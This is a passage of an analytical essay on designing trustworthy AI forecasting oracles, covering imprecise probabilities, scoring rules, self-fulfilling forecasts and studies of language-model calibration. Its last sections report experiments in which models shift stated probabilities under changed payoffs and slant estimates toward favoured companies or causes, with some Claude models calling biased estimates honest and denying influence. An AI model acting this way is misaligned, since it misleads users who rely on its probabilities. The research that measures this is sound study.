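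Even with a lower limit, though, the Guardrail would ignore why the probability is 5.1%. For the sprays, most of it comes from not knowing which theory is true, and a chemist could find out by mixing a few drops in a fume cupboard. If the test produced a lot of gas, the risk would rise to 90%; otherwise it would fall to about 0.6%. If chemists already completely understood a reaction with the same 5.1% risk, a test wouldn't change that figure, yet the Guardrail would treat the two cases alike.

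## Should the oracle report a single number or a range?

The two 5.1% risks suggest that a single probability can leave out something a decision needs, since a chemist could settle one risk with a quick test but no test would change the other. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* gives a simpler example, an alien coin that is symmetrical in shape but unlike any coin we have handled. We have no reason to favour either side, so we give heads a 50% probability on the next toss. We then toss the coin 1,000 times and get 500 heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is still 50%, although we now know far more about the coin.

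This makes no difference to a single bet on the next toss, but it does to other questions. Suppose we think, before the first toss, that every chance of heads from 0 to 100% is equally probable. The probability of two heads in a row is then one in three, compared with one in four for a coin we know to be fair. One head would raise the probability of another from 50% to 67%. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, one more head would raise it only to 50.05%.

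The difference also matters to a grower who can wait an hour for a better forecast. If a 10% chance of frost is only a rough guess, the new forecast might put it at 2% or 18%, with equal probability. These are the same chances as in the hilltop and valley gardens, so the lettuce grower's expected cost is again 45 euros if he covers his beds now and 30 euros if he waits and covers them only at 18%. Waiting is worth 15 euros to him and 4.50 euros to the grower with seedlings. The grower with cabbages gains nothing, because he leaves his beds bare at 2%, 10% and 18%.

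So the claim of sufficiency, that users need only the number, fails for the lettuce grower, because he also needs to know how much the 10% might change.

### What a range can mean

An oracle could add a range to its answer, such as "10%, but between 2% and 18%". This range might mean several things.

A range might summarise a distribution over probabilities, which assigns a probability to each possible chance of frost. This is the simplest form of second-order uncertainty, and it still yields a single number, the average of the possible chances weighted by their probabilities.

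A credal set is a set of probability distributions with no weights attached, so it has no average. It gives an event only a lowest and a highest probability.

Weight of evidence is the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's “Weight of Arguments”*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. If half the beans we draw from a bag are red, we can be more confident that half the bag is red after drawing 1,000 beans than after drawing two. Peden defends Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure weight as 1 minus the width of the probability range. On this measure, new evidence can reduce the weight. Suppose an urn holds 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones, so the probability of drawing blue is exactly 10% and the weight is 1. If we then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the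 urn, where somewhere between 20% and 100% of the tickets are blue, the weight falls to 0.2.

Finally, a range might describe computational uncertainty, the kind that more computation would remove.

For the alien coin, these ideas give very different ranges:

| | Before any toss | After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| Middle 95% of the distribution over the coin's chance of heads | 2.5% to 97.5% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
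| Credal set containing everything the evidence allows | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Computational uncertainty, once someone has done the sum exactly | none | none |

### The case for and against imprecise credences

Some philosophers think a credence can itself be a range. James Joyce argues that our beliefs should reflect our evidence, and that scanty evidence doesn't justify a precise number. Isaac Levi held that we can suspend judgement between probabilities, just as we can between theories. He thought that when we have to act, we should keep only the options that are best under at least one of those probabilities, and may use other considerations to choose among them.

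One argument for this view is that someone with precise credences can't be neutral about everything. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes someone who gives each toss of the alien coin a 50% probability of heads, and thinks that one head would raise the probability of another to 51%. She must then give two heads in a row a probability of 25.5%, so she is 74.5% confident that this won't happen, although she knows almost nothing about the coin. A credal set can assign the range 0 to 100% both to getting two heads in a row and to not getting them.

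Such a set may never narrow, however much evidence comes in. Roger White and Aron Vallinder call this problem inertia, and the credal set in the table is an example. Before the first toss, the evidence is consistent with a theory that toss 1,001 is certain to land heads whatever happens before it, and with another that it is certain to land tails. No result of the first 1,000 tosses conflicts with either theory, so both stay in the set even if all 1,000 land heads.

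Susanna Rinard replies that we should exclude the range from 0 to 100%. We could start with a range from 1% to 99%, for example, and also leave out theories that treat past tosses as irrelevant. But the evidence doesn't determine whether to start at 1% or 0.1%, so someone has to choose. For an oracle, this would be another choice like the choice of prior.

White's other objection concerns dilation, in which new evidence makes a range wider. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) gives an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, so the two may even be certain to match or certain to differ. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 50%. After we see the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, the range is 0 to 100%.

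This leads to odd decisions if people act on the worst case. Suppose a woman can have either 4 euros or a ticket that pays 10 euros if the second toss lands heads. Before the first toss, the ticket is worth 5 euros to her, so she prefers it. After she sees the first toss, the ticket is worth nothing in the worst case, so she prefers the 4 euros. She knows in advance that she will change her mind whatever she sees. Grünwald and Halpern point out that this can't happen with a single distribution or with credal sets that meet a condition called rectangularity.

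Adam Elga argued in 2010 that credences should always be precise. Suppose someone offers us two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if it rains and costs us $10 if it doesn't. The second swaps these outcomes. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both would be foolish. But if our credence in rain runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks bad at one end of the range, and many rules for acting on ranges would let us refuse both.

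Elga's argument and the problem of dilation are objections to acting on a credal set, not to telling a user that the evidence is thin. They do show that a range leaves the user with more to decide than a single number does. With either, she has to judge how bad each of the two mistakes would be, but a range also requires a rule for choosing when different probabilities in it favour different actions. A guardrail that relies on the most pessimistic plausible theory already includes such a rule.

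### The intervals in Scientist AI

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a confidence interval would let the system reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. He has a method for training the system to estimate its own uncertainty, though he said the mathematical guarantees don't formally require it.

The 2026 paper describes one way to get such intervals, which is to ask the Predictor about the posterior itself, for example whether the posterior probability of frost is below 15%. Bengio and colleagues point out that this question has a definite answer once the prior and the data are fixed, even if the posterior concerns something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. If the Predictor gives a 3% probability that the posterior is below 5% and a 97% probability that it is below 15%, then it gives a 94% probability that the posterior lies between 5% and 15%.

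But this interval covers only computational uncertainty. The posterior probability that the alien coin lands heads is 50% both before the first toss and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. A Predictor that computed it exactly would report no uncertainty in either case. The interval could also be very narrow for a 10% chance of frost that the next forecast will change to 2% or 18%, so it wouldn't help the lettuce grower decide whether to wait.

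Bengio and colleagues also define a property called epistemic caution (Definition 4.2), which limits how often the Predictor is overconfident. Let *Q* be the Predictor's answer, *P* the posterior, and ρ a number between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails at level ρ if

*Q* < ρ/2 while *P* > ρ, or *Q* > 1 − ρ/2 while *P* < 1 − ρ.

The earlier test for unjustified confidence, with its limits of 95% and 90%, is the case ρ = 0.1. A Predictor becomes epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions on which it fails the test shrinks towards zero as training continues.

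We saw that a Predictor can pass that test and still mislead a grower. Testing at every level doesn't solve this, because an answer that is too low fails at some level only if the posterior is more than twice that answer. A Predictor that reports 20% when the posterior is 30% passes at every level, even though the cabbage grower's threshold lies between the two.

The guarantee is also only an average over the questions people are likely to ask. If the Predictor fails on one question in 100,000 and people ask it ten million questions a day, it gives 100 overconfident answers a day. If all of these concerned the same unusual group of chemicals, the guarantee would mean little to a chemist who works with them. Bengio and colleagues compare such failures to those of a well-established scientific theory under conditions nobody has tested before.

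### Why no score rewards an honest range

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report its true probability. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no rule can do the same for ranges if the score is a single real number. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, proved a version of this result: if an honest range must do at least as well as any other report under every probability in the range, then the score must be the same for every report.

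Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who believes a single probability *p* for frost, and reports it, expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.24 at 40%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.24 at 60%. Suppose we also allow the report "40% to 60%". We have to set one penalty for this report if there is frost and another if there isn't, so its expected penalty plotted against *p* is a straight line.

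If the probability is 40%, a forecaster who believes the whole range must do at least as well by reporting it as by reporting "40%". The same holds for "60%" if the probability is 60%. The line for the range's expected penalty therefore can't be above 0.24 at either end, and because it is straight, it can't be above 0.24 in the middle. But a forecaster who believes exactly 50% expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying so, and would do better to report the range. We could remove that incentive by setting the range's penalty at 0.25 with or without frost. But "50%" already has a penalty of 0.25 in both cases, so nobody would have a reason to report the range instead. Other scores that reward honest single numbers have the same problem, because the expected penalty for an honest number follows a curve, and a straight line can't match it.

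In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that Joyce's view that credences are rational because of their accuracy conflicts with his view that they can be imprecise. They would require only that a rational person not expect any other credences to be more accurate than her own, rather than that she expect her own to be more accurate than any others. A score that met this weaker requirement would give forecasters no reason to lie about a range, but might not give them a reason to tell the truth either. According to Singh and colleagues, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield also found that continuous scores for imprecise credences fail.

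A similar problem arises if the oracle reports a distribution over probabilities. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks every probability of heads is equally likely. Both give a single toss a 50% chance of heads, so they expect the same penalty for any given report. If "certainly fair" is the best report for the first, it is also the best report for the second. A score based on a single toss therefore can't reward them for describing their different states of knowledge.

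Machine-learning researchers have nevertheless tried to train networks to report such distributions. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined a common method, which scores every probability in the distribution and averages the scores. Under the Brier score, a distribution split equally between 40% and 60% gets a penalty of 0.26 whatever happens, while certainty that the probability is 50% gets only 0.25, so training favours false certainty. They show that a network trained in this way on coin tosses would be certain that the chance of heads is 50% after one head in two tosses, just as it would after 500 in 1,000.

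Developers can add a penalty for certainty, but its size then affects how uncertain the network appears. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) proved that no proper score for these distributions exists under either of two broad conditions, though they note that these conditions don't cover every possible score. They conclude that a system can learn its second-order uncertainty only by Bayesian methods, starting from a prior.

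### Telling the forecaster how the user will decide

Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to indecision. A forecaster whose credence runs from 10% to 30% can't choose between two reports if one is better at 10% and the other at 30%. They propose that the user first tell him how she will resolve the ambiguity, for instance by taking the average or by assuming the worst. He then applies her rule to his own range and receives a share of what she gains by acting on his report. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* also turns to particular decision rules after its negative result.

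If she announces a single rule, no lie will earn him more than an honest report, but some may earn him just as much. If she acts on the midpoint, the reports "10% to 30%" and "20%" lead to the same action and earn him the same payment. If she fears frost and acts on the highest probability, the lowest one he reports doesn't affect his payment. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem arises with any rule under which she prefers one action to another whenever the first is better at every probability in the range.

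Their solution is for the user to announce a distribution over rules and pick one at random after receiving the report. For example, she could pick a random point along the range and act on the probability there. If the forecaster's true range is 10% to 30% but he reports "20%", she will act on 20% even when the point she picked would have given 12% or 28% on his true range. Under the Brier score, with all points equally likely, this dishonest report raises his expected penalty by about 0.0033. He does best by reporting both ends truthfully.

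The scheme works only if users adjust their actions to small changes in the probability. A grower who can only cover her beds or leave them uncovered does the same thing at 30% as at 40%, so she can't reward a forecaster for telling the two apart.

When a forecaster reports a range, its incentives depend on the user's decision rule. This isn't so for a single number, because under any strictly proper score a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its honest probability, whatever the user stands to lose. But if a forecaster is trained to give ranges to a grower who acts on the highest probability of frost, the lower end of those ranges might be useless, and her neighbour, who wants frost for his ice wine, needs the lower end.

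Some separation remains, because the developers don't need to know any particular user's rule. In Singh and colleagues' scheme, any distribution that gives every point along the range some chance makes honesty the best policy. The developers still have to choose that distribution, and if the network is imperfect, their choice influences which end of the range is more accurate. They also couldn't reward the Predictor with a share of real users' gains, because under the 2026 design it must not be rewarded for the effects of its answers. They would have to use imaginary users and recorded outcomes instead.

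### Ranges computed from a posterior

Bengio and colleagues could reply that they don't need a score for ranges. They can train the Predictor to give single probabilities for many statements, including ones about the alien coin's chance of heads, and then calculate a range from its answers. The table's ranges for that chance came from a posterior in this way.

This reply is right about training, but it leaves two choices to the developers, one of which is the prior. A designer's prior for the alien coin might be as concentrated around 50% as if she had already seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Before the first real toss, her range would be about 47% to 53%, while the even prior gives 2.5% to 97.5%. Both priors give a 50% probability of heads, so a user who saw only that number couldn't tell them apart, and the first toss couldn't show which range was better. Someone could check the ranges by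 tossing the coin repeatedly, but an event that happens only once doesn't allow that check.

The developers also have to choose how much of the distribution the range should cover. The three theories about the grower's sprays had posteriors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the probability of poisoning under them was 0.1%, 2% and 90%. The middle 90% of this distribution runs from 0.1% to 2%, which excludes the average of 5.1%. The middle 95% runs from 0.1% to 90%. With a limit of 3%, a guardrail that used the top of the range would allow the mixture if the range covered the middle 90% and block it if the range covered the middle 95%.

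The range also depends on how detailed the theories are. A forecaster's theories might describe the atmosphere so completely that each one gives frost a probability of either 0 or 100%. The range is then 0 to 100% whenever he takes both possibilities seriously, even if the weighted average is a well-supported 10%.

An oracle should therefore report a single number and let users ask how particular evidence would change it. The lettuce grower could ask what the next forecast is likely to be, and learn that it will be either 2% or 18%, with equal probability. The grower with the sprays could ask how probable poisoning would be if a test in a fume cupboard produced a lot of gas. The answers are ordinary probabilities, which each user can combine with what is at stake for her to decide whether to wait or test. When the next forecast arrives, the oracle's prediction about it can also be checked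 with a proper scoring rule.

Users would have to know which evidence to ask about, but the oracle could suggest tests. Those suggestions wouldn't help with a disaster that nobody knows how to test for. The oracle could still give a range of probabilities for it, but its width would depend mostly on the prior and the theories the designers had included.

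## What if the forecast changes the outcome?

The growers' forecasts had no effect on the weather, so the probability of frost was the same whether or not anyone published it. Forecasts about people often do affect the outcome. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their savings and cause the failure. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says such predictions are common and occur whenever a prediction concerns people.

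*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast invalidates itself, because people react to it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction and announce a number that will still be right once people have reacted.

### When a published number stays true

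The 2026 Scientist AI paper turns this idea into a condition on what the Scaffold, the code around the Predictor, may release. Suppose someone asks how probable *y* is, given *x*, and the Scaffold is considering the answer *q*. Bengio and colleagues require that

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)).

The term "do" means that the Predictor treats the release as an action, which can change the future but isn't evidence about the past. The released number must therefore still be the probability the Predictor assigns when it accounts for the release.

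Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the published probability of failure is under 30%, and the bank then fails with probability 5%. If the published figure is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 90%. Publishing 10% would be inaccurate, because the probability would then be 5%. Publishing either 5% or 90% would be accurate. An oracle can't choose between those two figures just by being honest or by gathering more evidence about the bank, because the probability of failure depends on which figure it publishes.

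The Predictor's probabilities are unambiguous, because "How probable is failure if we publish 5%?" has one correct answer, and so does the same question about publishing 90%. The ambiguity arises only when the Scaffold has to select a number to publish. So even if independence holds for everything the Predictor reports, it doesn't determine which number the public gets.

Sometimes no forecast matches the probability that results from announcing it. Suppose drivers choose a road if the forecast chance of a traffic jam there is under 50%, and avoid it otherwise. If the chance of a jam is 60% when they choose the road and 20% when they avoid it, every forecast under 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high.

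Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon excluded such cases by assuming that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. The graph of outcome against forecast, both running from 0 to 100%, is then an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The curve must cross or touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast, so at least one forecast is right. Real drivers wouldn't all change their minds at exactly 50%. If the chance of a jam fell steadily from 60% to 20% as the forecast rose from 40% to 60%, a forecast of about 47% would be right.

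But an unbroken curve can meet the diagonal more than once. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose depositors react smoothly and for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all consistent forecasts.

### Why accuracy can't settle it

If developers scored the oracle on what happens after it publishes, it would favour the consistent forecast with the lowest expected penalty, even if publishing that forecast made the bank likely to fail. A correct forecast of *p* has an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). For the smooth bank, this is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. The oracle would avoid 60%, but it would have no reason to prefer a bank that probably survives to one that probably fails. If the highest consistent forecast were 95% instead of 90%, its penalty would be about 0.05, and the oracle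 would score best by publishing it and causing a bank run.

Scoring of this kind can reward a false answer even when only one answer is consistent. Suppose the bank's chance of failure is 20% plus half the published figure. The only consistent forecast is 40%, which has an expected penalty of 0.24. If the oracle publishes 0% instead, the chance of failure falls to 20% and the expected penalty to 0.20. The oracle scores better by understating the danger because this makes the bank's future easier to predict.

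For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a score can be designed to make these errors as small as we like, if we know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But as the permitted error shrinks, the score must give accuracy exponentially more weight at some probabilities than at others. With three outcomes, no proper score can remove the errors in every case.

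Developers could instead retrain the oracle repeatedly, each time fitting it to the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, without rewarding it for influencing those outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms eventually reaches a forecast that needs no further correction. But the starting point can determine which forecast that is. In the first bank example, an oracle that began by publishing 20% would settle on 5%, because 5% of such banks would then fail. If it began with 40%, it would settle on 90%, and the bank runs would happen even though nobody had chosen them.

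### Publishing the safer answer

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the consistent answer with the lower predicted harm. Under that rule, the Scaffold would publish 5% for the bank.

This doesn't reduce accuracy, and it may prevent a bank run. But the published figure doesn't show that a single alarming rumour could make the bank fail. The value judgement is in the rule and in the definition of harm. If the harm is "the bank fails this year", 5% is the safer answer. If it is "depositors lose their savings", 90% might be safer for a badly run bank that would take another year's deposits and lose even more money.

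The Guardrail would sometimes make the choice unnecessary. Suppose the bank would fail with probability 10% if the oracle published nothing. Publishing 90% would raise the log-odds of failure by about 4.4, so a Guardrail with any reasonable release threshold would block that forecast. But if a panic had already started and the probability was 90% without a forecast, publishing 90% would not raise the risk. The Guardrail would then pass both answers, and the Scaffold would need its rule for choosing between them.

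When no answer is consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing one that comes close. In the traffic example, a forecast of 49% leads to a jam 60% of the time, so it is 11 points too low. A forecast of 50% leads to a jam 20% of the time, so it is 30 points too high. The closest whole percentage is 49%, but a Scaffold that publishes it to minimise the error would cause three times as many jams as one that publishes 50%. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up to prevent jams.

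### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose an oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. An unread answer can't affect events, so there is only one correct forecast. To train the oracle, they would occasionally hide an answer from everyone, wait for the outcome, and have an automatic system reward the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle would get no reward and would shut down before anyone read its answer, so it would gain nothing by influencing its readers.

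They tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If investors read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network forecast a profit of 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if the forecast had stayed hidden. When investors read the forecast, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come true, but the training never rewarded it.

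For the bank, the effect depends on how nervous the depositors already are. If the bank would fail with probability 10% without a forecast, the oracle reports 10%, the depositors stay calm, and the probability drops to 5%. If it would fail with probability 40%, the oracle reports 40% and sets off a run. The run harms the depositors just as much even though the oracle didn't aim to cause it. Heitzig objects that anyone who reads such an answer already knows she isn't in the world it describes, because in that world no forecast was given.

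The method works much better for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want the forecast to help us prevent what it predicts. If villagers have a 20% chance of drowning in a flood unless someone warns them, 20% is the number they need, even though it stops being true when they leave.

Hiding answers also has practical limits. The automatic system has to be able to check the answer, so the oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also mustn't put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would then learn to predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The 2021 design avoids wasting answers by hiding them only in the oracle's model of the world.

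In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the question on the assumption that the answer has no influence. A separate copy of the system would then check whether publishing the answer could do harm. This puts the value judgement in the decision to publish. People also have to decide what the imagined world contains, for example whether its depositors can still read other companies' forecasts.

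### Publishing a set of answers

Heitzig would let the forecast influence events but wouldn't let the oracle choose between possible forecasts. He imagines a founder whose start-up has three consistent probabilities of success, 10%, 80% and 90%, each of which would be accurate if the oracle announced it. By picking one, the oracle would make a decision about her future that she didn't ask it to make. He proposes that it report a credal set (a set of probabilities) instead.

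The set should remain correct whichever part of it a reader acts on, and contain only probabilities that could result in this way. To find the smallest such set, we start with the probability if the oracle says nothing, then add the probability that would result from announcing that number. We do the same for every part of the set so far until nothing new appears, which can take infinitely many steps. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists, even when no single number is consistent.

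The answers are simpler if we allow only intervals, and assume that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual numbers would produce. If the bank would fail with probability 10% without a forecast, the smallest interval is 5% to 10%. If that probability is 40%, the interval is 40% to 90%. The three methods compare as follows, if we also assume that a jam has a 40% chance without a forecast:

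| | Calm depositors | Nervous depositors | Traffic jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a forecast | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Safer consistent answer | 5% | 5% | none |
| Forecast as if unread | 10% (becomes 5%) | 40% (becomes 90%) | 40% (becomes 60%) |
| Smallest interval | 5% to 10% | 40% to 90% | 20% to 60% |

The smallest interval can change abruptly. It is 5% to 29% for a bank with a 29% chance of failure without a forecast, but 30% to 90% for one with a 30% chance. It also omits consistent answers too far from the starting point, such as 90% for the calm depositors. Heitzig offers a wider set that includes all the consistent answers, which would be 5% to 90% for either bank. He calls the choice between the two sets "a real modelling decision".

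The wider set treats both futures alike, but gives depositors almost no information. It also isn't neutral in its effects, because depositors who act on the worst number in the range will withdraw their money, and if enough of them do, the bank will fail. Depositors, rather than the forecaster, now make the value judgement, and their attitude to uncertainty determines the outcome.

Of the three methods, only the Scaffold's rule prevents a run by the nervous depositors, and it does so by openly steering them. That seems acceptable if someone with the authority to steer them has approved the rule. For a single important announcement, it would be better to show a bank regulator the Predictor's probability for each possible announcement, including none, and let the regulator choose. The Predictor would then supply only probabilities, and the decision would be made by someone who can be held responsible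 for it.

### How often the choice arises

Most questions don't require any of this. A forecast doesn't change a chemical's toxicity, for example. Even when a forecast affects the outcome, there is exactly one consistent answer if the effect is weak enough. The effect is weak enough if moving the forecast by one percentage point always moves the outcome's probability by at most some fixed amount less than one point. The bank whose chance of failure was 20% plus half the published figure meets this condition, because each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the risk.

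The strength of the effect depends largely on how many people listen to the forecast. Suppose the calm depositors' bank has a 10% chance of failure without a forecast, but the forecast now has only a tenth of its former effect. A forecast under 30% lowers the chance to 9.5%, and a higher one raises it to 18%. Only 9.5% is consistent, because a forecast of 18% is under 30% and would not alarm anyone.

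Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point about traffic. A service that millions of drivers use can change where the jams are, and its influence shrinks if a competitor takes some of its users. Competition would help less if the oracles had learned from the same data and gave the same answers. The difficult cases are therefore those where many people react strongly to the same number, as in a bank run, or where one reader largely controls the outcome, as the founder does.

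Even when only one forecast would be accurate once published, publishing it can do harm. If the bank in the 20%-plus-half example would fail with probability 20% without a forecast, publishing the only accurate figure doubles the risk to 40%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, as judged by statistical tests over many forecasts, but that such forecasts are often undesirable. People therefore still have to decide whether to publish a forecast, even when no other number would be accurate.

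## Do present language models keep their probabilities apart from the stakes?

Scientist AI is still a design, but people already ask ordinary language models for probabilities. Researchers have measured how accurate these probabilities are and, more recently, whether they change when the evidence is the same but the stakes are different.

### How far to trust a stated probability

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked each model how likely its answers were to be right. Some questions needed calculation, while others were nearly hopeless, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% expects a Brier penalty of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access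 and a minute per question, got 0.105.

Five models did worse than the guesser. That alone doesn't prove they were badly calibrated, because a model that is right half the time and reports 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. But no calibrated forecaster can expect a penalty above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's penalty of 0.367 shows overconfidence.

Newer models can be overconfident too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, which implies about two wrong answers, but 21 were wrong.

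Calibration also depends on the subject. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. On logic problems, reasoning through a problem widened Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap from 34 percentage points to 47. GPT-5.4's gap was 48 points before it worked on the problems. Both models had smaller gaps on trivia. On exercises about proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found gaps of 12 or 13 points for the three best models.

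A language model first learns to predict text, and part of the problem comes from the training that follows. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, and that training them to follow instructions and please human raters worsens their calibration, even when it makes them more accurate. Models trained this way are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. An older comparison, in *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the original model. The damage isn't inevitable, since the best models in *ConfidenceBench* had this kind of training too.

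### Against the best human forecasters

Language models now forecast world events about as well as the best people do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, led by one from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. It was the first AI to win, and other AIs came second and fifth.

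Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems may be copying market prices. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but it cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prediction-market prices the model was given. Dominus (2026) calculated that, after correcting for multiple comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were given by 11 August. The superforecasters' median hadn't beaten it either, and the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison with them relies on extrapolation.

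These successes are mostly on plain questions, such as who will win an election. A guardrail has to answer conditional questions, such as how probable a poisoning is if it releases an answer and how probable it is if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that, about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts consulted for the article thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

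### When only the payoffs change

A good forecasting record doesn't establish independence, because a forecaster may have no stake in most of the questions. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested independence more directly in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They described 200 cases from 20 public datasets in prose, including that of a 27-year-old student who had failed every course so far. They first asked how likely the student was to drop out, without mentioning any decision. In a separate conversation, they gave the same facts, added the costs of unnecessary support and of a missed dropout, and asked for both a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs and eight ways of presenting them.

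The six models were small ones from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. When they answered without reasoning first, adding the payoffs moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond the random variation between answers. A 16-point increase would turn a 10% forecast of frost into 26%, and the grower with cabbages would cover them unnecessarily. Given the payoffs, between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions also contradicted the probability they had just stated.

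The measure counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't show that the models became more cautious when the stakes were higher. Some of the movement may have been reasonable, because several presentations described insurance, bets or trades, and prices usually carry information about risk. If someone offers 100 euros of frost insurance for 9 euros, the risk of frost is probably below 9%. The researchers set these prices without regard to the risk, but the models weren't told this.

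The researchers reduced the problem by fine-tuning each model to repeat the probability it had given before it saw the payoffs, then choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The excess movement fell to between 2 and 12 points. It was two to three times larger on subjects missing from the training than on familiar ones, but new ways of presenting the payoffs made little difference. This training preserves the model's initial probabilities, including any bias in them.

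### When the model has a preferred answer

The payoff test covered only small models. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger ones for a different influence. The researchers asked the models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. In the prompt, the user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies, and the researchers varied only the company. They collected 1,000 answers for each company and each of three wordings.

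All three Claude models tested gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, their maker. The difference was 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 3.2 for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 didn't favour OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker, giving a probability about 1.2 points higher when the investment was in Google.

The company may have been relevant in the first test, because the user could have been asking whether that investment was safe. Betley and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the user quoted a tweet that doubted language models would lead to human-level AI. The company appeared only as a tag in the tweet, and the question was whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models by 2035. Opus 4.7 still gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

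They found much larger effects with rough estimates. In one test, the user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet. If the estimate was above a threshold, the user would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. The researchers swapped the two causes in half the prompts. The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should have given an estimate that led to the good donation about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such an estimate about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

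In one example, an estimate below 40 million spots would have helped the good cause. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning starts at 54 million, moves to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and settles on 36 million, repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. Users can allow for a bias they know about, as the growers could if they knew that the forecaster triples small probabilities. But the Claude models often denied being influenced, while Qwen models often said openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

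Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They developed most of the tests on Claude, and GPT's lower scores might only reflect weaker preferences about the causes and companies involved. Such a test can detect a bias only if the testers guess what the model prefers.

### When the operator or the user wants something

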